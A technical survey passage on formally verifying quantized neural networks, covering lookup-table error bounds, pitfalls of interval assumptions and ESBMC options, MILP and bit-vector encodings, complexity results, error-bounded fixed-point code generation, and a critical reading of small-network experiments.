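The table's accuracy limits |T(ũ) − f(ũ)| to ε, and the Lipschitz condition limits |f(ũ) − f(u)| to λ|ũ − u|. Each of the neuron's inputs is off by at most e_(l−1), so ũ and u differ by at most e_(l−1) times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. If ‖W_l‖ stands for the largest such sum in the layer, which is the largest absolute row sum of its weight matrix, then

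e_l ≤ λ‖W_l‖ e_(l−1) + ε

The inputs to the network are the same in both programs, so e₀ = 0. For a network with two sigmoid layers and a linear output layer, with λ = 0.25, row sums of 8 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Layer | Calculation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| First sigmoid layer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second sigmoid layer | 0.25 · 8 · 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Linear output | 8 · 0.03 | 0.24 |

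Each score can be off by up to 0.24. If the winning score is 0.24 too high in the model and its rival 0.24 too low, the gap between them is 0.48 smaller on the device. The user therefore has to replace `assert(y2 > y1)` with `assert(y2 - y1 > 0.48f)`. If the verifier proves the stronger assertion, class 2 also wins on the device. If the verifier finds a counterexample in which class 1 leads by more than 0.48, the device also gives the wrong answer, and the user can confirm this without running it. If neither class leads by more than 0.48, the winner on the device can't be determined from the model.

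For two particular classes the margin can be smaller. The error in y₂ − y₁ is at most 0.03 times the sum of the absolute differences between the two output neurons' weights. If that sum is 6, a margin of 0.18 is enough.

When λ‖W‖ is above 1, the error bound grows quickly with depth. With λ‖W‖ = 2, the bound after ten sigmoid layers is 0.01 · (2^10 − 1) = 10.23, which is useless for outputs between 0 and 1. When λ‖W‖ is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − λ‖W‖) at any depth. Tanh gives a looser bound than sigmoid for the same weights because its λ is larger, at 1. In the three-layer example, using tanh would raise the bound on the score error to 0.72 and the required margin to 1.44.

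The two small networks of Sena and colleagues would need substantial margins by this calculation. Their Iris network has one layer of tanh neurons, and the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 23.3. If its table returns the nearest of samples 0.01 apart, each score can be off by about 0.12, so the correct score must lead by about 0.23. The character-recognition network has two hidden sigmoid layers, a table error of 0.00247 and weight sums of at most 53.9. If its scores are linear, the margin is about 3.9. Both figures are pessimistic because they use each network's largest weight sum for every layer. But Sena and colleagues assert only that the correct score is the highest, with no margin, so their "safe" verdicts apply to a device with the same tables and arithmetic but need a further argument for a device with a library sigmoid.

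Fixed-point arithmetic adds another term, even if model and device follow the same rounding rule. Two products that differ very slightly can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so that rounding adds up to one quantization step q to the difference. A neuron with m inputs rounds m products, and the program also rounds the activation, which gives

e_l ≤ λ(‖W_l‖ e_(l−1) + m·q) + ε + q

In the 16-bit format of the character-recognition network, q is 1/512. For a second-layer neuron with ten inputs, λ·m·q is about 0.005, twice the table's error. The formula also holds only if no weighted sum overflows, because wrap-around can turn a tiny difference into one as large as the whole range of the format.

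### Interval assumptions that discard the violating run

The interval bounds that QNNVerifier adds to speed up the solver are `assume` statements too, and they are harmful if they describe a different program. Song and colleagues compute them before the fixed-point functions replace the arithmetic. In the 2.7 example, the second neuron's weighted sum is 2.741 in exact arithmetic, but 171/64, or about 2.672, in fixed point with inputs rounded down. A tight bound around 2.741, widened to whole 64ths, leads to this program:

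```c
fxp_t b = fxp_add(x1, fxp_mult(FOUR, x2));     /* 171 */
__VERIFIER_assume(b >= 175 && b <= 176);       /* around 2.741 */
/* ... first neuron and output ... */
assert(out >= 173);                            /* out would be 172 */
```

The only execution of this program violates the property, but the assumption discards that execution, so ESBMC has nothing left to check and reports "safe". Adding `assert(0)` at the end of the program exposes the fault. This assertion fails whenever an execution reaches it, so if it passes, the assumptions have removed every execution.

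With a range of inputs, this test can miss a wrongly discarded input. In the input box from the earlier sections, x₁ runs from 0.70 to 0.80 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.50. If the output must be at least 2.51, which is 161 in 64ths after rounding up, only (44, 28) of the 40 possible pairs of rounded inputs violates the requirement, with an output of 160. The interval for the second neuron in exact arithmetic runs from 2.50 to 2.80, so the program would include the assumption that the sum is at least 160. The sum for (44, 28) is 44 + 4 · 28 = 156, so ESBMC would discard this pair and report a false "safe". `assert(0)` would still fail as expected, because other pairs survive. Together, the bounds on the two neurons remove six of the 40 pairs.

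Sena and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which Frama-C analyses the fixed-point code and correct bounds include the sum of 156. Because the two descriptions conflict, a user of the released tool should inspect the C file that goes to ESBMC. If its lower bound for this neuron is 160, Frama-C computed the interval from the wrong program.

If the program asserted the bounds instead of assuming them, ESBMC would report (44, 28) as a violation of b ≥ 160. Once ESBMC has proved a bound, the program can safely assume it, so a user can work through the network layer by layer, asserting each layer's bounds before assuming them for the next. The extra solver work offsets some of the time that the intervals save. Sena and colleagues saw that saving only for properties that ESBMC declared safe, which are the verdicts that a false assumption can make wrong.

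Another fix is to widen each bound by the largest possible rounding error. Rounding the inputs down lowers x₁ + 4x₂ by less than five steps, so a lower bound of 155 covers every fixed-point execution.

### The verifier's switches

Verifier options can also change the model. Sena and colleagues switched off ESBMC's array, pointer and division checks, which the tool performs by default according to its *Documentation*.

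*SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software*, by Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva, explains how an early version of ESBMC treats a table read outside the array. The solver's arrays are unbounded, so the read returns an unconstrained value, and a separate check has to report the error. With that check off, ESBMC considers every possible value for the read, which can produce a spurious counterexample. On the device, the same read may return whatever is next to the table in memory, or crash the program.

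A user can keep the output proof fast and still cover this danger by running ESBMC a second time with the checks on and the output assertion removed. If range comparisons come before the table read, the second run should be easy, because they limit the index whatever the weights are.

ESBMC may not have reported overflow of a C integer inside a fixed-point function, because the 2021 command line does not include `--overflow-check`. *Documentation* now lists integer overflow as a default check, but another ESBMC page uses that option to turn it on.

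The remaining switch, `-fixedbv`, encodes `float` and `double` as fixed-point bit vectors. Cordeiro and colleagues use this encoding because exact floating-point formulas become too large. They call it an over-approximation, which may add behaviour that the real program lacks. It can also remove behaviour. *Encoding floating-point numbers using the SMT theory in ESBMC*, by Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, shows this with a program that copies x into y and asserts that x equals y. In floating point, the assertion fails if x is NaN, because NaN does not equal itself. The fixed-point encoding has no NaN, so ESBMC never reports the failure. According to ESBMC's *Usage*, `--floatbv` selects floating-point arithmetic.

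This option affects the `float` values passed to the ⟨k,l⟩ functions, but not the functions themselves, which already compute with integers. CBMC's version uses half of the bits for the integer part and half for the fraction. If ESBMC does the same with a 32-bit `float`, an input can only be a multiple of 2^(−16). That is fine enough for the 16-bit Iris format, which has ten fraction bits. The 32-bit Iris format has 26, so the verifier would check only one in 1,024 of the inputs that the format can represent, and a "safe" verdict would not cover the others.

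In code that still computes with `float`, the option can change which table entry the program reads. Suppose the samples are 0.01 apart and the index is `(int)(u * 100.0f)`. For u = 0.01, single-precision arithmetic gives index 1. With 16 fraction bits, 0.01 becomes 655/65536 and the product is about 0.9995, so the index is 0. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that such rounding can change a program's control flow.

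The `-fixedbv` option can invalidate interval bounds even when the user computed them in the right order. Frama-C analyses `float` variables as floating-point numbers, but ESBMC with this option treats them as fixed-point numbers, so a tight bound from Frama-C can exclude values that occur in ESBMC's version of the program. For a floating-point device, the user should verify with `--floatbv`. For a fixed-point device, the user can declare the inputs and weights as integers from the start, so that there are no `float` variables for the option to change.

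## Exact encodings and error-bounded code generation

Some of the dangers in the previous section, such as misleading verifier switches and interval bounds, come from translating the network into C before passing it to the solver. One way to avoid them is to encode the quantized network's integer arithmetic directly as a formula, which leaves C out of the proof. Another is to generate fixed-point C code together with a proof that its outputs stay within a chosen distance of the original network's outputs. With a direct encoding, the solver can prove or refute one property of one integer network. The error bound doesn't establish any such property by itself, but an engineer can combine it with a proof about the real-valued network.

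### Encoding one rounded multiplication

With six fraction bits, 47/64 times 31/64 has the integer product 1457, and rounding 1457/64 down gives 22. Suppose that 47 is a weight and the solver has to consider every possible input x. It then needs a constraint that ties the rounded product y to x. With bit vectors, the constraint is almost the C code itself:

p = 47 · x, y = p >> 6

The shift adds almost nothing to the solver's work, because it only drops six bits.

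Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) has no shift. A MILP solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, where some of the numbers have to be integers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, replace the shift with two inequalities for an integer y:

p/64 − c ≤ y ≤ p/64, where 63/64 ≤ c < 1

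For x = 31 and c = 63/64, y must lie between 21.78 and 22.77, so it can only be 22. The allowed interval is shorter than 1, so it never contains two integers. It always contains the rounded-down value, because the fractional part of p/64 is at most 63/64.

Other rounding rules need other inequalities. For rounding to the nearest step, Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, use

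64y − 32 ≤ p < 64y + 32

which gives y = 23 for p = 1457 and sends ties upwards. All these constraints are linear only because the weight is a known constant. A product of two unknown numbers, as in an interpolated lookup table, does not fit into a linear program directly.

The choice of c matters because MILP solvers compute in floating point and accept small constraint violations. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers, and their solver, Gurobi, treats a value as an integer if it is within 10^(−9) of one. For 16-bit numbers, c is then only about 2.3 · 10^(−10) below 1. If p/64 is exactly 22, the solver could accept a value just above 21 as the integer 21. The correct value, 22, also remains feasible, so this error could produce a spurious counterexample but could not hide a real one. Setting c to 63/64 avoids the error.

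For a complete neuron, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, add up the products in a wide register, shift the total once, add the bias, and clamp the result between 0 and a maximum. A bit-vector formula expresses the clamp as two if-then-else choices. In a linear program, a ReLU with input q and output z needs a variable s that is either 0 or 1, and a constant K larger than any value in the network:

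z ≥ 0, z ≥ q, z ≤ q + K(1 − s), z ≤ K·s

z equals q when s is 1 and equals 0 when s is 0. Each undecided ReLU therefore adds one yes-or-no choice to the solver's search.

These encodings, which researchers call bit-exact, are exact only for a device that rounds as the formula does. Giacobbe and colleagues write that their shift rounds towards zero, but the arithmetic shift in their formula rounds down. If the products add up to −0.5 steps and the bias is 3 steps, the neuron outputs 3 when the shift rounds towards zero and 2 when it rounds down. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes rounding to the nearest value, but its formula also rounds down. An engineer has to compare the formula itself with the device, as with `fxp_mult`.

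Overflow needs the same care. Giacobbe and colleagues assume registers wide enough that sums never overflow. Mistry and colleagues saturate results instead, because wrap-around is difficult to express in a linear program. Their general formula gives the correct limits for 8-bit results, −128 and 127, but their worked examples use −256 and 255, the limits for a 9-bit number.

### Solving whole networks

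Giacobbe and colleagues tested their encoding on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had 890 neurons, presumably including the input pixels, and they quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They looked for attacks, small changes to an image that change the network's classification. The SMT solver Boolector found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes.

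Boolector timed out on every case above 6 bits when the formula added the products in one long chain, but it could solve the larger cases when the formula added them in pairs. Sena and colleagues saw almost no effect from the same change, but their longest sum had 25 products, while a neuron connected to every pixel of an MNIST image has 784.

The experiment also showed why a proof for one number format does not carry over to a format with more or fewer bits. Rounding 5/16 to the nearest representable number gives 1/2 with one fraction bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If a property requires at least 0.3, the exact value and the one-bit and three-bit results satisfy it, but the two-bit result does not. Giacobbe and colleagues also found such reversals in their MNIST networks.

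Their method can also encode two copies of a network in one formula. They used this to compute the largest possible difference in predicted mathematics grade between two students who differ only in gender. The difference grew as the number of bits fell.

*An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed fixed-point numbers as a standard type for SMT solvers, alongside integers and bit vectors. Until then, every project had written its own definitions, which made methods hard to compare and code hard to reuse. With a shared theory, a user writes a fixed-point multiplication as one operation, and the solver's developers implement its meaning once. The prototype translated the operations into bit vectors or real numbers. Mistry and colleagues report that the bit-vector translation was faster, so the theory makes formulas easier to write correctly but not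 easier to solve.

Henzinger and colleagues made the bit-vector formulas smaller by removing branches that interval bounds had already decided, giving each variable only the bits it needs, and reusing multiplications. For example, once 3x has been computed, 6x needs only a shift.

The second technique is easy to check on the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. With 10-bit numbers, a general rule reserves 22 bits for the sum of two products. In the usual input box, the second neuron's total before the shift is at most 64 · 51 + 256 · 32 = 11,456, which fits into 15 bits, including the sign.

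On a 6-bit MNIST network with layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the older encoding solved 93% of the cases and the new one solved all of them when each pixel could change by one step. When each pixel could change by four steps, the older encoding solved 1% and the new one 56%. The median time per solved case fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 seconds.

Nearly all of this came from the interval bounds. With all techniques enabled, Henzinger and colleagues solved 318 cases. They solved only 88 without the branch removal, but 315 without the narrower variables and 316 without the shared multiplications. This supports using Frama-C's intervals in the C pipeline. It also makes it important to correct a misprint in the paper's rule for deleting a clamp. The neuron's whole interval has to lie inside the allowed range, but the printed rule requires only that the two overlap. A tool that followed the printed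 rule would remove clamps that the device needs.

Rounding turns each smooth piece of a ReLU into a huge number of small constant steps, which the two inequalities for y avoid listing. Henzinger and colleagues expected these steps to make methods based on linear programming do badly on quantized networks. Mistry and colleagues' mixed-integer linear program (MILP) solved all of the same 400 MNIST cases in 5.5 seconds on average, while the improved bit-vector encoding averaged 90 seconds and timed out on 82. On 400 images of clothing, the bit-vector encoding timed out on 206 and the MILP on none.

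Mistry and colleagues describe their MILP method as faster by an order of magnitude in most cases. That holds for the average times but not for the median times on MNIST, which were 5.4 seconds for MILP and 5 seconds for bit vectors, measured on different computers. MILP's advantage came from the difficult cases. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, MILP did worse than a bit-vector encoding. It timed out on 40 of 180 properties with one thread and on 20 with eight, while the bit-vector encoding timed out on 5.

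MILP's running time stayed roughly level from 4-bit to 16-bit formats, whereas the bit-vector version of the fixed-point theory timed out on every format above 4 bits. A MILP solver stores each variable as a double-precision number regardless of format, so extra bits change only the limits.

Later work mostly refines these two approaches. *QVIP* (2022) is another verifier based on integer programming. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a gradient-based search for counterexamples and a faster way to compute bounds. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), negative numbers slowed the bit-vector solver Bitwuzla considerably, so the encoding sums the products for positive and negative weights separately and subtracts once at the end. For 2x₁ − 3x₂ with non-negative inputs, the solver computes 2x₁ and 3x₂ before subtracting, so it multiplies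 only non-negative numbers.

Downing and colleagues count violations instead of only looking for one. They compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements. For one patient, with two measurements allowed to vary, the first network misclassified 12 of 1,089 possible inputs and the second misclassified 273. An ordinary verifier would have reported "unsafe" for both. Across 11 such input regions, however, the second network classified an average of 95.4% of inputs correctly, compared with 90.4% for the first.

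### Is the quantized problem harder?

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

Finding an input that violates a property made of linear inequalities is NP-complete for a real-valued ReLU network. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property may be a bit-vector formula.

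Their proof turns logical statements with "for every" and "there is" into networks. Take the statement "for every a there is a b different from a", where a and b are single bits:

1. The network uses numbers with one bit position for each possible value of a, so two positions here.
2. It represents a by the constant 01, since a is 0 in the first position and 1 in the second.
3. It represents b by a free input, whose two bits are the choices of b for the two values of a.
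4. The property compares a and b bit by bit and requires a difference in every position.

The input 10 satisfies the property, so the statement is true. The statement "there is a b different from every a" is false. Here b cannot depend on a, so the network copies one bit of b into both positions, giving 00 or 11, and neither differs from 01 in both places.

With 20 "for every" variables, the network needs numbers 2^20 (about a million) bits wide. The problem description stays short because it contains only the width, which takes 21 binary digits to write. The network then tests a million combinations in one pass.

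*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that if the weights are already stored in the device's format, verification is NP-complete even for bit-vector properties. A proposed violating input is only a few short integers, and a computer can check it by running the network once. The same argument works for a network with lookup tables, because reading a table is fast. For linear properties, the problem stays NP-complete even if the description gives the bit width as a short binary number. The harder result needs both a bit-vector property and that short description, which can specify million-bit numbers that no microcontroller uses.

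Henzinger and colleagues offered their theorem as a partial explanation of why verifiers could handle larger real-valued networks than quantized ones. The explanation fails for an 8-bit classifier with the property y₂ > y₁, because verifying it is in the same complexity class as the real-valued problem. The difference in speed has to come from the solvers and encodings, which is consistent with the large gains from both later encodings.

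### Choosing formats from an error bound

A generator can also start from the permitted error and work out how many bits each number needs. In *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks*, Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji (2022) generate integer-only C code from a trained network, a word length and an error threshold. They write a format as ⟨M,L⟩, where M describes the size of the integer part without the sign and L is the number of fraction bits. Each weight and neuron can have its own format.

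They derive M from the size of the numbers, and a linear program chooses every L. Its main constraints are:

- M + L ≤ 31 for every number in a 32-bit program, which leaves one bit for the sign.
- The M and L of a weight and its input together add up to at most 31, so that their product fits.
- No neuron has more fraction bits than its inputs.
- Each output has enough fraction bits for the threshold. For 0.02, which lies between 2^(−6) and 2^(−5), it needs at least 6.
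- A further inequality is meant to keep the error of each neuron's weighted sum below the threshold.

Their example is a network with three layers of two neurons each and the input (2, 0.5). To compute the first product, 3.5 · 2, the code stores 2 with 29 fraction bits, shifts it right by six places, and multiplies it by 112, which represents 3.5 with five fraction bits. The result is 1,879,048,192, which is below the signed 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647. The code then shifts the product right by 19 places to get 3584, which represents 7 with nine fraction bits.

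The floating-point network's final outputs are 74.8136 and −22.0094, and the integer code's are 74.8242 and −22.0078. The larger error is about 0.011, within the threshold of 0.02.

The constraints do not guarantee that the error stays within the threshold for every network. For example, with a threshold of 0.02, they accept six fraction bits throughout for a single neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂. But if both inputs are 2.0156, the code truncates them to 2 and outputs 8, while the exact result is 8.0624, an error about three times the threshold.

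The fault lies in the last constraint, where Benmaghnia and colleagues replace a sum of powers of two with a sum of their exponents to keep the constraint linear. For example, 2^(−5) + 2^(−5) is 2^(−4), but adding the exponents gives 2^(−10). Before this replacement, their error formula gives an error of up to 0.1875 for a neuron with two inputs in this format, which would have ruled the format out.

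A second weakness is that the ranges come from samples. Benmaghnia and colleagues run the network on sample inputs, record the largest values, and then declare the code valid for every input in the recorded range. But two inputs in that range can combine to produce a larger value inside the network than any sample did, which could cause an overflow. Interval analysis would prevent this by bounding the network's internal values for every input in the range.

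For the two-neuron network, a sound error bound is simple to calculate. Only truncating the inputs causes errors, each smaller than one step of 2^(−l), where l is the number of fraction bits. One neuron has weights 2 and −3 and the other has 1 and 4, so each can be off by at most five steps, and the output error is less than 10 · 2^(−l). The network exceeds the required 2.52 by 0.03. With nine fraction bits the error bound is about 0.0195, so the property holds for the fixed-point program. The eight-bit bound of about 0.039 is too large to prove the property.

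This approach separates the two proofs. One tool proves that the real-valued network meets its requirement with some margin, and the generator keeps the error below that margin. The same error bound then works for every property whose margin exceeds it. For classifiers and deeper networks, the error recurrence in the previous section gives the margin.

Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) pursue the same goal in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*. They use MILP to choose a format for each part of a feedforward network, aiming to use as few bits as possible while guaranteeing the error bound and preventing overflow. They overestimate errors to keep the optimization manageable, which can require extra bits but does not weaken the guarantee. They tested the method on networks used as controllers in embedded systems.

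In experiments by Benmaghnia and colleagues, word length limited which error thresholds could be met. Their solver found 32-bit formats for all seven test networks at a threshold of about 0.001. With 16 bits, six of the seven reached a threshold of about 0.06, and with 8 bits only two reached 0.5. For classifiers, the integer code gave the same answers as the original on all eight inputs they compared, but this does not prove that the two agree on the rest of the input range.

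### Searching for a format with counterexamples

Error bounds are conservative because they are calculated as if all errors add up in the worst way. In *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, Matos and colleagues (2024) instead search for a small format and then check it. The search finds a quantized network that agrees with the original on a list of known inputs. A verifier then checks whether the two networks agree on a whole region of inputs. If they don't, it returns an input on which they differ, which is added to the list for the next search.

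As an example, suppose the requirement of 2.52 divides the two-neuron network's outputs into "pass" and "fail", and the device rounds its inputs down. The original network passes everywhere in the input box.

1. The list starts with the input (0.749, 0.498). With four fraction bits the output is 2.5, a fail, and with five it is 2.625, a pass. The search proposes five bits.
2. The verifier checks the whole box and finds (0.70, 0.45), for which the five-bit program outputs 2.5. This input joins the list.
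3. With six bits the output for the new input is still 2.5. With seven it is 2.53125, so the search proposes seven bits.
4. The verifier finds no disagreement in the box and accepts seven bits.

The general error bound required nine bits, and an earlier section's argument, tailored to this property, required eight. The search finds that seven are enough, but it has to verify each candidate, and the result holds only for this region and this comparison. Some larger formats may not work, because rounding can make a property fail again as bits are added.

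This approach still needs either the encodings or the C pipeline for the check. Its result also depends on what "agree" means. Two classifiers that always choose the same class can still produce different scores, and both can make the same mistakes.

### What each method covers

The methods differ in what they can express and in what they leave out:

| Method | Sigmoid and tanh | Rounding and overflow | Example of network size | Errors in the code |
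|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking of C (Sena and colleagues) | lookup tables | whatever the C functions compute | 25 inputs, 19 neurons | covered if the checks are on |
| Bit vectors (Henzinger and colleagues) | not included | one shift per neuron, registers wide enough | 784 inputs, 106 neurons | not covered |
| MILP (Mistry and colleagues) | not included | rounding down, saturation | 784 inputs, 522 neurons | not covered |
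| Error-bounded generation (Benmaghnia and colleagues) | straight-line segments | truncation, a format per number | 200 neurons | array accesses not covered |

The direct encodings handle much larger networks. The largest that Mistry and colleagues tested has 268,800 weights, compared with 310 in the character-recognition network of Sena and colleagues. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Mistry and colleagues verified networks that use ReLU, which is piecewise linear, while Sena and colleagues verified networks that use sigmoid and tanh.

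A direct encoding could in principle include a lookup table. A bit-vector solver can use the theory of arrays, and a linear program can use one binary variable per entry. A complete 8-bit table would add 256 such variables for every neuron. The published encodings don't include lookup tables, so an engineer with an existing sigmoid network has to extend them or use the C pipeline.

A direct encoding also cannot reveal mistakes in the C program, because its formula comes from the network file. Suppose a programmer indexes the weight array of the two-neuron network as `W[j][k]` instead of `W[k][j]`. For the input (0.749, 0.498), the program outputs 1.996 instead of 2.745. A MILP proof that the output is at least 2.52 remains correct for the network, but the device violates the property. ESBMC would find the mistake by checking the output property on the C code, but its array checks would not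 report it, since every access stays inside the array.

Ordinary tests would expose such a swap immediately, but they are less likely to find a lookup-table index that goes out of bounds only for a rare, extreme input. For a large ReLU network, an engineer can use a direct encoding to prove the output property, a model checker to prove that the C code never reads outside its arrays, and tests to compare the program with the encoding on many inputs. These checks do not protect against someone changing one bit of a stored weight after deployment. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses that threat.

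## Experiments on small networks

Most of the evidence for the C pipeline comes from experiments that Sena and colleagues ran in 2021 with ESBMC 6.6.0, on a server with 128 GB of memory. The running times are out of date, but the verdicts are still useful for judging how lookup tables, number formats and interval bounds affect a proof.

### Networks and properties

The experiments used three groups of networks:

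- The Iris network has four inputs, seven tanh neurons and three outputs, one per species. Its data set has 50 flowers of each species.
- The vowel network is the character-recognition network of the earlier sections. It reads images of 5 × 5 pixels. Its training set had only 200 images, half of them vowels, with or without noise, and half other patterns.
- The 45 ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance use ReLU.

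For Iris, Sena and colleagues drew boxes around a typical flower of each species and required the network to name that species everywhere in the box. They used nine box sizes, R1 to R50, given as percentages of each measurement's range. For the vowels, they used five sizes, L10 to L120, given in grey levels on a scale of 255. This gives 27 properties for Iris and 25 for the vowels. Most tests ran all 52 properties in 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit formats, making 156 cases.

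With table samples 0.01 apart, ESBMC declared 94 cases safe and found counterexamples in the other 62. The safe verdicts were distributed as follows:

| Word length | Iris, out of 27 | Vowels, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 23 | 10 |
| 16 bits | 24 | 6 |
| 32 bits | 25 | 6 |

The vowel network is fragile. In the 16-bit format, changing each pixel of the letter "I" by at most 10 grey levels can change the network's answer. Sena and colleagues suspect that the small training set caused this fragility, and note that fragile networks may also have made their counterexamples easier to find.

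### What made verification feasible

Sena and colleagues switched parts of their method on and off to see which ones mattered. Expression simplification was essential. Slicing saved a little time, mostly in cases that were already quick. Constant propagation, which computes in advance whatever does not depend on the inputs, made no difference because a robustness property lets every input vary.

Yices was the fastest SMT solver, in some cases by a factor of 100 over Boolector. Bitwuzla took about as long as Boolector, and Z3 failed to finish most cases. Sena and colleagues suspect that Yices did well because it handles formulas that combine bit vectors with arrays well.

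Frama-C's interval bounds also cut verification time by up to a factor of 100, but only for safe properties. To prove a property safe, the solver has to rule out every input as a counterexample, and a bound can rule out many at once. The solver needs only one counterexample to refute an unsafe property, and it apparently found those quickly without the bounds.

ESBMC's own interval analysis saved almost no time. Sena and colleagues explain that it handles only integers, while their programs compute mostly in floating point. This explanation is odd for fixed-point programs, whose arithmetic consists of integer operations, but it would make sense if Frama-C had analysed the programs before the fixed-point functions replaced the floating-point arithmetic. If the analysis came first, a bound could discard an execution that violates the property, as an earlier section showed. Sena and colleagues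 report how the bounds changed the running times, but they do not compare the verdicts with and without the bounds.

### How fine the lookup table has to be

The experiments compared tables of three resolutions, all covering inputs from −6 to 6:

| Distance between samples | Safe | Violated | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 62 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 0 | 66 |

Replacing the coarsest table with the middle one changed only one verdict, for a vowel property that went from violated to safe. With the finest table, 66 cases did not finish, including all 62 in which the middle table had produced a counterexample. These runs stopped because they needed too much memory, although Sena and colleagues call them timeouts and set no time limit.

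The failures on the violated properties are surprising, since interval bounds had not helped with these properties and they seemed easy to refute. One possible reason is that Frama-C's bounds come close to proving many of the safe properties by themselves, so the solver hardly has to use the table. To construct a counterexample, however, the solver has to select a table entry for every neuron, and the finest table has 12,001 entries.

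The finest table confirmed 90 of the 94 safe verdicts, which gives them some support. Part of this agreement is automatic, because every number in the 8-bit Iris format is a multiple of 0.25 and the two finer tables therefore return identical values. Both tables also stop at ±6 and use the same fixed-point functions, so the comparison would not reveal an error in the cutoff or the functions.

The MATLAB run described earlier separately confirmed all of the counterexamples. Sena and colleagues first write that the tables in these experiments had two decimal places, but in their discussion of limitations they write three. The tables must have had two, because with three decimals ESBMC produced no counterexamples to check.

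### Verdicts that change with the number of bits

Sena and colleagues then verified the same properties at every word length up to 32 bits, starting from 6 bits for Iris and 7 for the vowels. These are the numbers of integer bits that the networks need to avoid overflow, so each further bit makes the fraction longer. The result changed at least once for 10 of the 27 Iris properties and 16 of the 25 vowel properties. Nine of the vowel properties only switched between "violated" and "unfinished", but the others switched between "safe" and "violated". Some examples are:

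| Property | Safe at | Violated at |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa R40 | 6, 7 and 9–32 bits | 8 bits |
| Setosa R50 | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Versicolor R40 | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
| Virginica R40 | 6, 8, 9 and 11–32 bits | 7 and 10 bits |
| Vowel "A", L20 | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits, except two unfinished runs |
| Vowel "U", L20 | 7, 8, 10 and 12–32 bits | 9 and 11 bits |

A large box contains every smaller box around the same centre, so a violation in the small box is also a violation in the large one. ESBMC's verdicts were consistent with this, as it never declared a box safe after finding a counterexample in a smaller one at the same word length. However, it left some large boxes unfinished even though it had already found a counterexample in a smaller one. For the vowel "A" at 14 bits, it found a counterexample in L20 and then ran out of memory on L120, which contains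 the same input.

Sena and colleagues attribute the changes to the size of the boxes. Each of these properties is close to the point where the network stops being robust, so a small change in rounding can change the verdict. They suggest testing a set of properties at many word lengths and choosing the shortest length beyond which the verdicts stay the same.

Setosa R50 shows the danger of this rule. Its verdict stayed the same for 24 consecutive word lengths, then changed at the last one, 32 bits. Moving from 31 to 32 bits only halves a quantization step that is already about 0.00000003, so rounding could have caused the change only by an unlikely coincidence. A fault in the C functions is at least as plausible, because a 32-bit fixed-point number uses every bit of an ordinary C integer and ESBMC may not have been checking for integer overflow.

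ESBMC found a counterexample to the Setosa R40 property only at 8 bits, and MATLAB confirmed it along with the others. Sena and colleagues do not specify the number format of the MATLAB version. If it used MATLAB's usual double precision, the input violates the property in almost exact arithmetic, so the "safe" verdicts at 16 and 32 bits are false for the real-valued network. If it used the 8-bit format, the check shows that the lookup table did not cause the counterexample, but not whether the real-valued network violates the property.

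The number of bits affected running time less than you would expect from the size of the formulas. Sena and colleagues found no general increase in time beyond 16 bits. For shorter words, time tended to increase with the number of bits, but it varied by six orders of magnitude between properties. They think the size of the input box and the number of active neurons probably matter more.

### Why everything was "safe" without fraction bits

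ESBMC reported all 27 Iris properties as safe in the 6-bit format ⟨6,0⟩, which contains only the whole numbers from −32 to 31. The network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each measurement becomes either 0 or 1. If the program rounds down, every measurement below the maximum becomes 0. A small box around a typical flower then contains a single quantized input, (0, 0, 0, 0), so the network's output is the same throughout the box.

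A safe verdict at 6 bits is no evidence that the network still classifies well. A program that answered "setosa" for every flower would be robust, because its answer would never change, but it would be right for only 50 of the 150 flowers in the data set.

Rounding explains why the answer stays constant within a box, but not why ESBMC accepted the assertion for all three species. According to Sena and colleagues, the assertion requires the named species to score higher than every other. If inputs round down, the smallest boxes for setosa, versicolor and virginica all contain only (0, 0, 0, 0), so the network produces the same scores in all three boxes and the assertion can hold for at most one species.

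There are several possible explanations. Rounding to nearest may have kept the three typical flowers apart. The assertion may have accepted ties, or it may have compared each answer with the network's own answer at the centre of the box. The interval assumptions may have discarded every execution, in which case any assertion passes. Adding `assert(0)` to the 6-bit programs would test this last possibility.

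### Vowel results that do not match the stated format

The vowel network needs seven integer bits to avoid overflow. But when Sena and colleagues show the counterexample images for the 8-bit network, they give ⟨4,4⟩ as an example of a coarse format. The largest number this format can represent is 7.9375, so many sums would overflow.

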